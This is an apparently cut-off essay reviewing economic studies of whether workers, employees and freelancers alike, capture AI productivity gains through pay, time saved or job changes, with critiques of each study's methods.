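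Employer support was associated with a large increase in the share of workers who had used a chatbot, but a much smaller increase in how much each user gained. About 15 percent of users without any employer support reported saving more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot, compared with 19 percent of users with all three kinds of support. Multiplying these figures by the share of workers who had used a chatbot gives about 6 percent of all workers without support and 18 percent of those with all three kinds, a difference that comes mostly from the number of users. Some employers may encourage AI because their staff have more use for it, but the results barely changed when Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for workers' tasks and for the size, age and productivity of their firms.

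Employers who support AI use may also get more work from their employees. Among chatbot users, 8 percent of those without employer support reported new kinds of tasks because of chatbots, compared with 18 percent of those with all three kinds of support. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure that people used it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent reported more work because of AI, largely from dealing with students who used it.

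Users who took on new tasks had no detectable increase in pay or recorded hours, although records of hours wouldn't show whether they were working harder. Some may have welcomed the new tasks.

### Do workers gain by changing occupation?

A worker can change jobs to get paid for a gain that her employer won't reward. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT came out. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024.

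Some evidence suggests that AI helped people change occupations. Before ChatGPT's release, there was no growing gap in how often later chatbot users and non-users did so. The link between chatbot use and changing occupations was strongest for IT support staff and present to some extent for office clerks, who don't need a license to enter their occupations and often choose their own tools. There was no link for teachers and accountants, who need years of training that a chatbot can't replace.

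But the 12 points can't be read as AI's effect on pay, because the comparison group is all other Danish workers who had jobs in both months, most of whom probably stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation for better pay, so those who switched without using AI may have gained a lot too. If their earnings grew 10 points faster than other workers', only 2 of the 12 points could be due to AI. Higher average pay in the new occupations accounts for just 3 of the 12 points.

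The cause could also run the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that people who have just started a new job may use a chatbot because they have more to look up. They also surveyed people who were working in one of the 11 occupations in 2024, so their sample includes people who moved into those jobs but leaves out many who had left them, perhaps for worse ones. A better test would compare AI users who switched jobs with similar non-users who also switched.

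Humlum and Vestergaard think these moves could lead to higher pay, but they still consider it an open question whether AI's productivity gains will reach workers' pay. The number of users who have switched is still too small to raise average pay.

### Taking the gain as time

An employee can benefit from AI without a raise if she keeps the time it saves. In a survey from May and June 2025, Suh and Oh found an average time saving of 3.8 percent among recent AI users in South Korea. About half of these users had saved little or no time, while some had saved more than 20 percent. For the average user, about 70 percent of the saving came from a single task.

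The Korean survey found no correlation between the time workers saved with AI and the change in their output. This is consistent with workers keeping the time for themselves, but it doesn't show that AI left output unchanged. If every user produced 10 percent more, whether AI saved them two hours or none, there would also be no correlation. More than a third of users said their output had fallen. Some of them explained that they weren't yet used to AI, but the share is high enough to suggest that some users may have misunderstood the question.

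Extra leisure at work doesn't account for the whole saving either. Suppose an employee spends 40 hours a week at her workplace and actively works for 36 of them. Saving 3.8 percent of her active working time gives her 82 minutes a week, but the 1.3-point increase in leisure's share of time at work accounts for only about 31. She might use the other 51 minutes to go home earlier, or the survey answers may be inconsistent. If she goes home earlier on the same salary, she still keeps that time.

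Workers seem to value the time they save. Among people who reported the same change in output, those who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction. But a time saving of 3.8 percent went with an increase of only about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Satisfied workers may also be more inclined to think that AI saves them time.

### Does the free time last?

Leisure on the job is close to a direct gain for the worker, because the employer doesn't have to hand anything over, but it lasts only until the employer responds. Suppose the clerk is expected to process 800 invoices in a 40-hour week, and AI lets her finish in 38.8 hours, leaving her 72 minutes to herself. If her manager notices and raises the target to 825 invoices, she works 40 hours again for the same $1,200, and the employer gets the gain.

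If working faster this month means a higher target next month, workers have a reason to hide how fast they can work. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A clerk who hides her use of AI protects her free time, but she can't point to that use when she asks for a raise, and her colleagues can't learn from her. Hiding it could still be a sensible choice, since chatbot users in Denmark seem to have rarely received raises.

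It is unclear how many workers conceal their use of AI, since neither the Danish nor the Korean study measured this. The 41 percent of Danish workers who used chatbots without any support from their employer were not necessarily hiding it. Many employers allowed chatbots without encouraging them or had no policy, and only about 6 percent of workers said their employer prohibited chatbots.

The Danish survey offers a hint about what happens when employers know. Where employers encouraged chatbots, users who saved time were about 1 percentage point less likely to expect more breaks, about 1 point less likely to expect more leisure, and 3 points more likely to expect to do more of the same tasks. These differences suggest that employers claim some of the saved time, but they are small, and the ones for breaks and leisure could be due to chance.

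The answers also describe expectations rather than behavior. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what they would expect to do if AI saved time on a task, and 85 percent chose other tasks. Someone who intends to spend the time on another project may take a longer break instead, or her manager may have already assigned her other work for that time.

How long workers can keep the time AI saves them probably depends on how closely their employers can measure their output. A researcher who has a month to write a report can finish early without anyone noticing. But if a customer support agent's employer supplies her AI assistant and software counts every issue she resolves, her manager can see that she is faster and assign her more chats the same day.

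## Has pay risen or fallen in jobs and industries exposed to AI?

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in Denmark, a method that misses pay changes across a whole occupation. To find such changes, American studies compare occupations or industries with different AI exposure, but their results conflict.

Studies disagree about whether pay has risen or fallen in jobs and industries exposed to AI. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) finds faster growth in exposed industries, and Makridis and Johnston add in an article about the same research that wages rose too. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a large increase in exposed workers' earnings. In contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo, finds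 that real pay has fallen behind in exposed occupations. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also finds that real pay has fallen behind, concentrating on knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and professional services. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds little difference in pay but a growing shortage of jobs for young workers in exposed occupations.

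| Study | Data and period | Groups compared | Exposure measure | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Makridis | Records covering over 95% of US employers, 2017–2024 | The same industry in different states | Tasks AI could do, by each industry's pre-pandemic mix of jobs | Total wages +4.8%, hourly pay about +1% | +3.9% |
| Edlich and Slok | Official occupation survey, 2015–2025 | 321 occupations | Tasks seen in use of Claude | Real average pay −6.5% | No clear change |
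| Azar and colleagues | The same official survey, 2018–2025; online profiles and job postings to June 2026 | Occupations within an industry or firm | Tasks AI could do | Median pay −4.9%, starting pay −10.8% | No clear change |
| Chen and colleagues | Household survey, 2010 to August 2025 | Occupations above and below median exposure | Tasks seen in use of Claude | +$89 a week in 2010 dollars | Unemployment rate +0.2 points, close to zero |
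| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records, 2021 to June 2026 | Occupations by exposure, within age groups | Tasks AI could do | Little difference in base pay | −19% at ages 22–25 |

The sizes of these estimates are not directly comparable, because Johnston and Makridis give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, while Azar and colleagues compare a job at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

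The estimates are also relative, so a negative one does not necessarily mean that pay fell. According to official figures listed by Edlich and Slok, real pay rose 3.0 percent for general office clerks and 3.6 percent for restaurant cooks between 2022 and 2024. A study that compared only these two occupations would find a negative effect of 0.6 percentage points for the clerks.

### How much of the added output goes to workers?

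Johnston and Makridis compare the same industry in different states. Oil companies in Texas and Oklahoma, for example, employ programmers and bid writers in different proportions, so the industry is more exposed to AI in one state than in the other. Following the industry in both states over time lets them remove the effects of changes that hit the whole oil industry or a whole state's economy.

In the article, an additional standard deviation of exposure goes with about 10 percent more output by 2024, 3.9 percent more employment and 4.8 percent more in total wages. Wages make up roughly 60 percent of output, which gives:

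> workers' share of added output = 0.6 × 4.8 / 10 = 0.29

In an industry that produces $100 and pays $60 in wages, output rises by $10 and wages by $2.88, so workers receive about 29 cents of each added dollar. Makridis and Johnston describe the other 71 cents as profit, but they calculated that amount by subtraction, and it also has to cover any additional equipment, software and taxes. They report that labor's share of output falls by five percentage points, but their figures imply a drop of about 3 points, from 60 to 57.2 percent.

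Only a small part of the 29 cents went to higher pay per worker. Employment rose by 3.9 percent, so most of the added wages went to additional employees, some of whom presumably left jobs in other industries. Output per worker rose by about 5.9 percent and pay per worker by about 0.9 percent, so pass-through was around 15 percent. That is at the upper end of the range Card and colleagues found for firms' productivity gains before AI.

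Census data on individuals also show a small increase in pay. By 2023–2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 1.0 to 1.1 percent higher hourly wages. The gain was 1.4 percent for college graduates and 0.46 percent for other workers, and the latter amounts to 14 cents on an hourly wage of $30. Women and workers under 31 gained slightly more than men and older workers. The estimates are much larger when they include people who moved into better-paid occupations.

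The estimate that workers get 29 cents of each added dollar depends heavily on the output estimate. In their working paper, Johnston and Makridis report that output rose by 7 percent rather than 10 percent. If total wages still rose by 4.8 percent, workers would get 41 cents, and pass-through per worker would nearly double.

The results also depend on the type of exposure. In industries where AI raises workers' output but still requires their judgment, employment rose by about 4 percent and wages grew. In industries where AI could do tasks without human help, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly, so pay per worker probably fell.

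Makridis and Johnston give radiology as an example of work that AI augments. Software flags suspicious scans, and people still make the diagnosis. US hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training places in 2025, but Edlich and Slok's list shows 10 percent fewer radiologists employed in 2024 than in 2022. Official figures for small occupations are noisy, so we can't infer much about AI from either number.

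Workers gained most where people often change jobs. Makridis and Johnston divided states by their job turnover in 2016–2019, before the new tools existed. Exposure to AI was associated with higher employment in high-turnover states but had almost no effect on it in low-turnover states, where the wage gains were also smaller. They conclude that workers share in AI's gains by moving to growing firms and occupations, and that rules that make moving harder, such as unnecessary occupational licenses, leave more of the gains with owners. This is plausible, but the two groups of states may differ in other ways that affect how exposed industries grow.

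### Did AI cause the growth?

The growth in exposed industries began in 2021, a year or more before ChatGPT came out. Makridis and Johnston attribute it to earlier business tools, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the marketing writer Jasper and Microsoft applications built on GPT-3. They also point out that venture capital investment in AI startups rose 139 percent in 2021.

This explanation is weak. Copilot was in limited testing until June 2022. Venture capital reflects what investors expected, and 2021 was a boom year for startups of all kinds. The estimated effect also seems too large for the amount of AI in use. Generative AI saved about 1.4 percent of US work hours in late 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker. Exposed industries would have saved a larger share of their hours, and AI can raise output in other ways, but a 10 percent increase from one standard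 deviation of exposure is hard to reconcile with that figure.

The pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, because it moved a lot of business online, which favored companies with many programmers and office staff. Controlling for industry doesn't fully remove this effect, because the same industry can consist mainly of head offices in one state and field operations in another.

Makridis and two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels, have since studied reported AI use instead of exposure. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, they find that output after 2020 grew faster in the states and industries where workers reported frequent AI use in 2025–2026. The differences in employment were too imprecise to be informative, and the pattern for output disappeared when they used employers' reports, which were available only by industry. They describe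 the results as "descriptive rather than causal". They measured AI use after most of the growth had happened, and companies that are doing well may buy more AI.

The 29 cents therefore reasonably describes how exposed industries divided their recent growth, if the 10 percent figure is right. How much of that growth came from AI is unknown.

### Is pay falling behind in exposed occupations?

Edlich and Slok's results imply that average real pay in highly exposed occupations was about 6.5 percent lower in 2023–2025 than it would have been if it had changed in line with pay in other occupations since 2015–2022. This figure comes from a coefficient of −0.0667 on the logarithm of real pay. Their headline result is that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, and elsewhere they write that wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly. Neither wording is quite right, because their method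 compares average levels of pay between the two periods, not annual growth rates.

Even 6.5 percent is probably too high. Edlich and Slok define high exposure as a score of at least 0.5, meaning Anthropic has seen people use Claude for at least half of an occupation's tasks. Only 11 of the 321 occupations qualify, including programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. In the white paper's list, average real pay fell by 0.9 percent in these 11 between 2022 and 2024 and rose by 0.4 percent in the other 310, a gap of only 1.3 percentage points. When Edlich and Slok moved the cutoff to 0.4 or 0.6, the estimated effect shrank to −1.9 or −1.7 percent.

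This is probably because the main estimate doesn't use the cutoff. Edlich and Slok also report an estimate for blue-collar work, which includes none of the 11 high-exposure occupations, so they could not have calculated it by comparing those occupations with the rest. They probably used the exposure score itself. In that case, −0.0667 is the predicted difference between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1, although the highest actual score is 0.75. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.15, so the implied pay gap is about 3 percent.

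The results for low-paid workers are even less reliable. Edlich and Slok report a 10.7 percent decline in the bottom quarter of occupations by pay and a 24.3 percent decline in service occupations. They advise caution about the service estimate, which is based on 239 yearly observations. The only highly exposed service occupation is medical transcriptionist, where real pay fell by only 1.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. Over the same two years, real pay rose 2.6 percent for customer service representatives and 3.2 percent for data entry keyers, both among the lower-paid of the 11 occupations.

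Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping AI's gains by holding down wages, but they have no data on profits or on what the workers produced. Their paper comes from Apollo, an investment manager, which discloses that it may hold positions inconsistent with the paper's views.

Azar and colleagues use the same official pay survey more carefully, comparing occupations within the same detailed industry and year and adjusting for how easily people can do each job from home. Pay in more and less exposed occupations followed similar paths before 2022, and the difference in 2023 was too small to distinguish from zero. Median real pay was then lower at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, by about 6.7 percent in 2024 and 4.9 percent in 2025. Employment showed no clear change.

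The main doubt is whether the less exposed jobs are a fair comparison, because pay for low-paid work has risen quickly in recent years for reasons that have little to do with AI. The study's knowledge-intensive industries include administrative support and waste management, which employ many cleaners and security guards. In Edlich and Slok's list, real pay from 2022 to 2024 rose 4.4 percent for childcare workers and 3.1 percent for cashiers, but only 0.4 percent for accountants. If cleaners' pay rose about as fast as childcare workers' or cashiers', office workers in the same industry would appear to lose from AI.

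Azar and colleagues try to deal with this by giving more weight to occupations that are comparable in other respects. They also use a second dataset to compare people in the same occupation at different firms and in different cities, whose exact jobs differed slightly in exposure before ChatGPT. They still find lower pay where exposure was higher. This makes it less likely that the cleaners explain the whole result, though the comparison relies on fine distinctions between job titles.

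Slower raises for office workers can narrow the pay gap between graduates and others. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes another paper by the same three economists, who estimate that by 2026 pay was about 8 percent lower with full exposure to AI than with none. This could account for 28 percent of the fall in the college wage premium since 2022. The economists say the finding does not show cause and effect, and the blogger who posted it doubts that AI is causing the change.

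Ahn and Carollo (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find a milder version of the same pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They report that workers with high AI exposure used to get larger raises than others, but that this advantage shrank markedly after language models arrived. People in exposed jobs who changed employers still got larger raises. If exposed workers had been getting larger raises for years, a slowdown could look like harm from AI in one study, while a study that only compared their raises with other workers' could still find them ahead.

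### The $89 raise

Chen and colleagues are the outlier. They call an occupation exposed if the share of its tasks that appear in people's conversations with Claude is above the median. Using synthetic difference-in-differences, they compare each exposed occupation's earnings after ChatGPT's release with those of a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose earnings had moved similarly before it. On average, weekly earnings in exposed occupations ended up $89 higher, in 2010 dollars, with almost no change in unemployment.

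This raise, about $130 a week in 2025 dollars, is suspiciously large, because the time AI saves the clerk in the earlier example is worth only $36. Employers would have to pay exposed workers several times the value of the workers' apparent productivity gain.

Much of the increase could arise because Chen and colleagues measure earnings in dollars and exposed occupations paid more to begin with. If everyone gets a 5 percent raise, someone on $1,600 a week gains $80 and someone on $800 gains $40, so the gap grows by $40 even though both got the same percentage raise. Matching earlier trends reduces this problem but may not remove it when pay growth speeds up.

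The survey also changed how it records high earnings. Until April 2024, it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning that amount. Since then, it has assigned the top 3 percent of earners their average pay. If 5 of every 100 people in an occupation earn $5,000 a week, the change raises the occupation's recorded average by about $106, or roughly $70 in 2010 dollars, without anyone getting a raise. Exposed occupations have more high earners, and the sharp increase in these occupations' earnings appears in 2024 and 2025. Until someone repeats the analysis with percentage changes and a consistent limit on recorded pay, the $89 is poor evidence that AI has raised wages.

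### Starting pay and the chance to leave

A change in the market for clerks should show up first in the pay of new hires, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. Azar and colleagues test this by comparing occupations within the same firm and year, using data from Revelio, a company that compiles online career profiles and job postings. By 2026, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure lowered advertised pay by 8.7 percent and starting pay by 10.8 percent.

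Starting pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions was not significant. The decline in junior positions also affected workers over 40. The overall decline is larger than the decline in either junior or mid-level positions, which may mean that the mix of new positions also changed. The first version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared exposed firms with other firms and found that starting pay fell by 6.3 percent in junior positions and 5.9 percent in mid-level ones. Both versions found declines, but they are not independent evidence because they rely on data about the same labor market from the same research project.

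Revelio estimates most of its starting salaries from job postings, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, using a person's job title, employer and location. The salaries in postings are real, but not every posting lists one. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, New York City and California began requiring employers to post pay ranges, which changed which jobs had visible pay. Azar and colleagues control for changes in each metropolitan area, but this would miss any effect of the laws that differed by occupation.

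Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different answer using records from the payroll company ADP, which show the base salaries that employers actually pay. Among young new hires, they find no obvious relationship between AI exposure and growth in real starting pay. Among older new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Only people who stayed with the same employer had slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs. But base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, so these figures would miss a firm cutting a new analyst's bonus, for example.

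Azar and colleagues have better evidence that exposed workers are staying in their jobs. Between the same two levels of exposure, the share of workers who move directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its level before ChatGPT. The share who left and didn't soon find another job barely changed. Ahn and Carollo find a similar decline in job switching using a different survey.

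Workers with fewer places to go have less bargaining power. Economists measure this with the separation elasticity, the percentage by which departures fall when an employer pays 1 percent more. Azar and colleagues estimate an average of 2.27 and find that it declined after ChatGPT in highly exposed occupations but changed little elsewhere. Under a standard model of an employer with some power to set wages:

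> value a worker adds / her wage = 1 + 1 / (2 × separation elasticity)

At an elasticity of 2.27, the ratio is 1.22, so a clerk who earns $30 an hour adds about $36.60 an hour in value. If the elasticity fell to 2, the ratio would rise to 1.25 and the employer could pay her about $29.30 for the same work. AI could therefore lower her pay without changing her tasks, because fewer other employers wanted clerks. Azar and colleagues treat this formula as an illustration, since it ignores bargaining, pay norms and anything besides money that workers like about a job.

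Fear of losing work to AI may add to the effect. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which American workers, on average, saw a 20 percent chance of losing their jobs to AI within two years. Workers who see that risk are probably less likely to push for a raise or leave a secure job. Yet Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI exposure on job postings or layoffs.

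### Fewer jobs for young workers

AI can also reduce what workers earn by keeping some of them out of a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. That is a 19 percent fall in the more exposed occupations relative to the others.

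The 19 percent is a shortfall relative to other young workers, and only a little over half of it is an actual decline in employment. Total employment at these ages fell by about 2 percent. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at the firms grew by 6 percent. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or be dismissed, so the shortfall came from reduced hiring.

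The type of AI use matters here too. In occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, employment of young workers fell. Where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, it did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This fits Johnston and Makridis's finding that employment rose only where AI needs human collaboration.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution:

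- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the shortfall is 18 points. It drops to 9 once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 6 in a slightly different set of firms, where it could be due to chance. They argue that this may remove too much, because AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
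- **Earlier trends.** Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their relative employment rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, and this was complete by the time ChatGPT came out. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.
- **Coverage.** ADP's customers include few very small firms. In the Census Bureau's much broader survey, the shortfall between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, and the margin of error includes zero.

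In professional, information and financial services, the Census survey and the ADP data both show employment of young people growing more slowly in exposed jobs than in others, with similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. In education, health and public administration, the Census survey shows it growing about 25 points faster in exposed jobs, while the ADP data show it growing slightly slower. Some young people whom banks and software firms didn't hire may have found office jobs in hospitals, schools and government. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for part of the difference between the datasets.

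The evidence that AI contributed to the shortfall has become stronger with time. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and has grown since, long after interest rates peaked. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations, and it is larger in states where people use Claude more. Higher interest rates or a technology slump could have started the decline, but they don't explain why it continued. AI probably accounts for a meaningful part of it, at least in business services.

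The shortfall is also compatible with Hartley and colleagues' finding that exposure had no significant effect on job postings. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, so a large change for them has little effect on the total. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites official figures that also show a small difference: jobs in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent while total employment grew by 0.8 percent.

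### Which disagreements are real?

Some of the conflicting findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose insurance companies in one state use a lot of AI-exposed labor and those in another state use less. In the more exposed state, analysts' pay rises 2 percent and security guards' pay rises 5 percent. In the other state, the increases are 1 and 4 percent. Johnston and Makridis would compare the two states and find that exposure raised pay by 1 point. Azar and colleagues would compare analysts with guards and find that exposure lowered it by 3 points.

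Changes in who has a job can also distort average pay. If an office has 30 experienced clerks at $31 an hour and 10 beginners at $23, the average is $29. If five beginners leave and the office doesn't replace them, the average rises to $29.86, or about 3 percent, though nobody got a raise. So when employers hire fewer young people, pay can appear to rise in studies that don't follow individuals or adjust for experience. This could account for part of the increase that Chen and colleagues found, and stable average pay in exposed occupations may hide some weakness.

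Studies disagree about whether pay for new hires has fallen. Azar and colleagues find that starting pay in exposed jobs has fallen by about a tenth relative to other jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no such decline in base salaries. Both studies cover American workers up to June 2026 and use similar exposure scores. They cover different employers and industries, and bonuses could explain part of the difference, but a decline this large should be visible in payroll records. For base pay, the Brynjolfsson finding deserves more weight because it comes from payroll records, while Azar and colleagues use modeled salaries.

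The studies also can't show how much of any change is due to AI. The jobs with high exposure scores are mostly office jobs, which have also been affected by a pandemic boom, a shift to remote work and a rise in interest rates within a few years. Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't would help, but ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which ones use AI. Even that comparison might not isolate AI's effect, since firms often adopt AI because their business is already changing.

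On the most defensible reading, a clerk's real pay has probably grown a few percent less since 2022 than pay in jobs with little AI exposure, and AI may be one of the reasons. Even on the most favorable credible estimate, from Johnston and Makridis, workers in exposed industries got raises of about 1 percent while output per worker grew several times as fast.

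## Do self-employed people keep the gains from AI?

A freelance translator has no manager to raise her targets when she works faster, so self-employment is the closest available test of the direct route. But she can't control what her clients will pay. Other translators can use the same model to undercut her, clients can use it instead of hiring her, and the online platform where she finds clients takes a fee.

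### A translator who works twice as fast

Suppose she does 8 jobs a week at $150 each. Each job takes 4 hours, and she also spends 8 unpaid hours a week finding clients and sending invoices. She earns $1,200 in 40 hours, or $30 an hour. Then AI halves the time she needs for each job.

| | Price per job | Jobs per week | Hours per week | Weekly income | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $150 | 8 | 40 | $1,200 | $30.00 |
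| With AI, price holds | $150 | 8 | 24 | $1,200 | $50.00 |
| With AI, price halves | $75 | 8 | 24 | $600 | $25.00 |
| With AI, price halves and jobs fall | $75 | 6 | 20 | $450 | $22.50 |

If the price per job stays the same, the translator earns two thirds more per hour and can take 16 hours off a week or look for more clients. If the price halves along with the translation time, she earns less per hour than before AI, because her unpaid hours haven't shrunk. She would need $90 a job to earn the same per hour as before. At half price, getting back to $1,200 a week in her old hours would take 16 jobs, and she couldn't spend any more time finding them than she does now.

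If she charges $150 a job, another translator with the same model can charge $130 and still earn about $43 an hour. Translators have a reason to keep undercutting each other as long as translating pays better than the other work they could do. The price could drop below $90 if AI lets people with weaker language skills produce acceptable translations. It will drop more slowly if clients prefer a translator they trust, and she may find more work if lower prices lead clients to order more translations.

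A freelancer who bills by the hour can lose the gain even without competition. The translator's $150 for four hours works out to $37.50 an hour. If she billed at that rate, a two-hour job would bring in only $75. To keep the gain, she would have to raise her rate or charge by the job.

A platform's percentage fee takes much less of the gain from AI than a large price cut does. If AI raised a self-employed worker's income from $30 to $50 an hour, a 10 percent fee would lower those figures to $27 and $45. She would keep $18 of the $20 gain, or 90 percent.

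### What happened to freelancers' work

The best early evidence comes from Upwork, a large online marketplace for short projects. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers there from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT came out, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others. Designers and artists had similar losses after image generators came out. Freelancers with good track records were not protected and may have lost more.

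The average freelancer in the data earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2 percent loss is about $10 a month. The study had no data on income from elsewhere, which many presumably had, and no reliable data on hours. A writer who earned 5.2 percent less but needed half the time would have made almost 90 percent more per hour. Still, the results suggest that writers as a group did not turn faster work into higher earnings on the platform.

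Demand for some kinds of work fell much further. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell 21 percent relative to postings for more manual work. Postings for image creation fell 17 percent. Some freelancers left the platform, which would leave more of the remaining jobs for those who stayed. This may be partly why Hui and colleagues found a smaller decline per freelancer.

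*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. Its estimates imply that contracts per freelancer fell about 7 percent in translation, the work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure. In the last year of the data, the shortfall was almost 10 percent.

These percentages are approximate because Siddiq and Zhang add 1 to each quarterly contract count before taking logarithms, since more than half of the counts are zero. Their sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026, so it misses people who closed their accounts. It also excludes newcomers. If newcomers using AI took work from established freelancers, the estimate would show a decline even if total demand had not changed.

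Siddiq and Zhang also found that before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong credentials and reviews won more contracts than others, as did those who charged more. By the last year of the data, both advantages had shrunk more in exposed work than elsewhere, by about 10 percent for strong profiles and 8 percent for high prices. They call this commoditization, meaning that clients treat freelancers as more interchangeable and care more about price. One would expect this if AI makes the work of weaker and stronger freelancers more alike.

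The evidence on price is weaker than the evidence on credentials. The shift toward cheaper freelancers is statistically clear only in the last year, and Siddiq and Zhang observed each person's hourly rate only once, in March 2026. A freelancer who cut her rate in 2024 to keep her clients would appear to have always charged the lower rate. They report that rates change little over time, which limits the problem.

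### When clients use AI instead

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied clients using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where he works. Firms that used freelance platforms in early 2022 spent 0.66 percent of their total spending on these platforms in late 2021, but only 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers on these platforms in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

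Stevens selected firms that were using freelancers at the start, and some of them would have stopped anyway. A company that needed a logo in 2022, for example, may not need another in 2025. AI's share of spending also rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so much of the AI spending probably served purposes other than replacing freelancers.

Stevens estimates that firms that had relied most on freelance platforms spent only 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending there. For the next most reliant group, the figure was 30 cents. The firms may have hired employees, paid freelancers directly or dropped the projects, and the data omit spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, so the estimate doesn't show that 3 cents of AI replaced a dollar of work. The study's other results imply about 5 cents rather than 3 for the most reliant firms, since AI's share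 of their spending rose 0.8 percentage points while the freelance share fell 15.

AI still can't finish most larger freelance projects alone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which AI agents attempted real projects that professionals had already been paid to complete, in fields such as graphic design, architecture, video and web apps. Human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent less than a year earlier. Newer models will probably do better.

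Clients can buy less from freelancers even when AI can't finish the job. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. One, a web developer, described clients who build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck and hire an experienced developer for the rest. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a *Guardian* report on the growing number of listings for people to fix AI output, work for which freelancers say clients offer low pay.

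### Fewer jobs for beginners

Clients can most easily use AI for the small, simple jobs that many freelancers start with. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), on why side income is getting harder to earn, reports that Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell from almost 15 percent of Upwork postings in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, their number fell 29.3 percent, while all postings fell 19.1 percent. Weak demand for freelancers in general may partly explain the decline, but it would not explain why entry-level projects fell faster.

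Novice freelancers are losing work even in fields where AI creates demand. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites Teutloff and colleagues' finding that demand in fields such as machine learning programming rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. *AI and jobs* reports that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

In experiments with employees, beginners often gained most from AI, but their employers had already hired them and given them work. A novice freelancer may also become much faster with AI, but this helps her little if clients stop posting the jobs she could do. Siddiq and Zhang found a shift toward cheaper freelancers, but this doesn't contradict the point, because everyone in their sample had already found work on Upwork by 2022.

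### Do prices fall as work gets faster?

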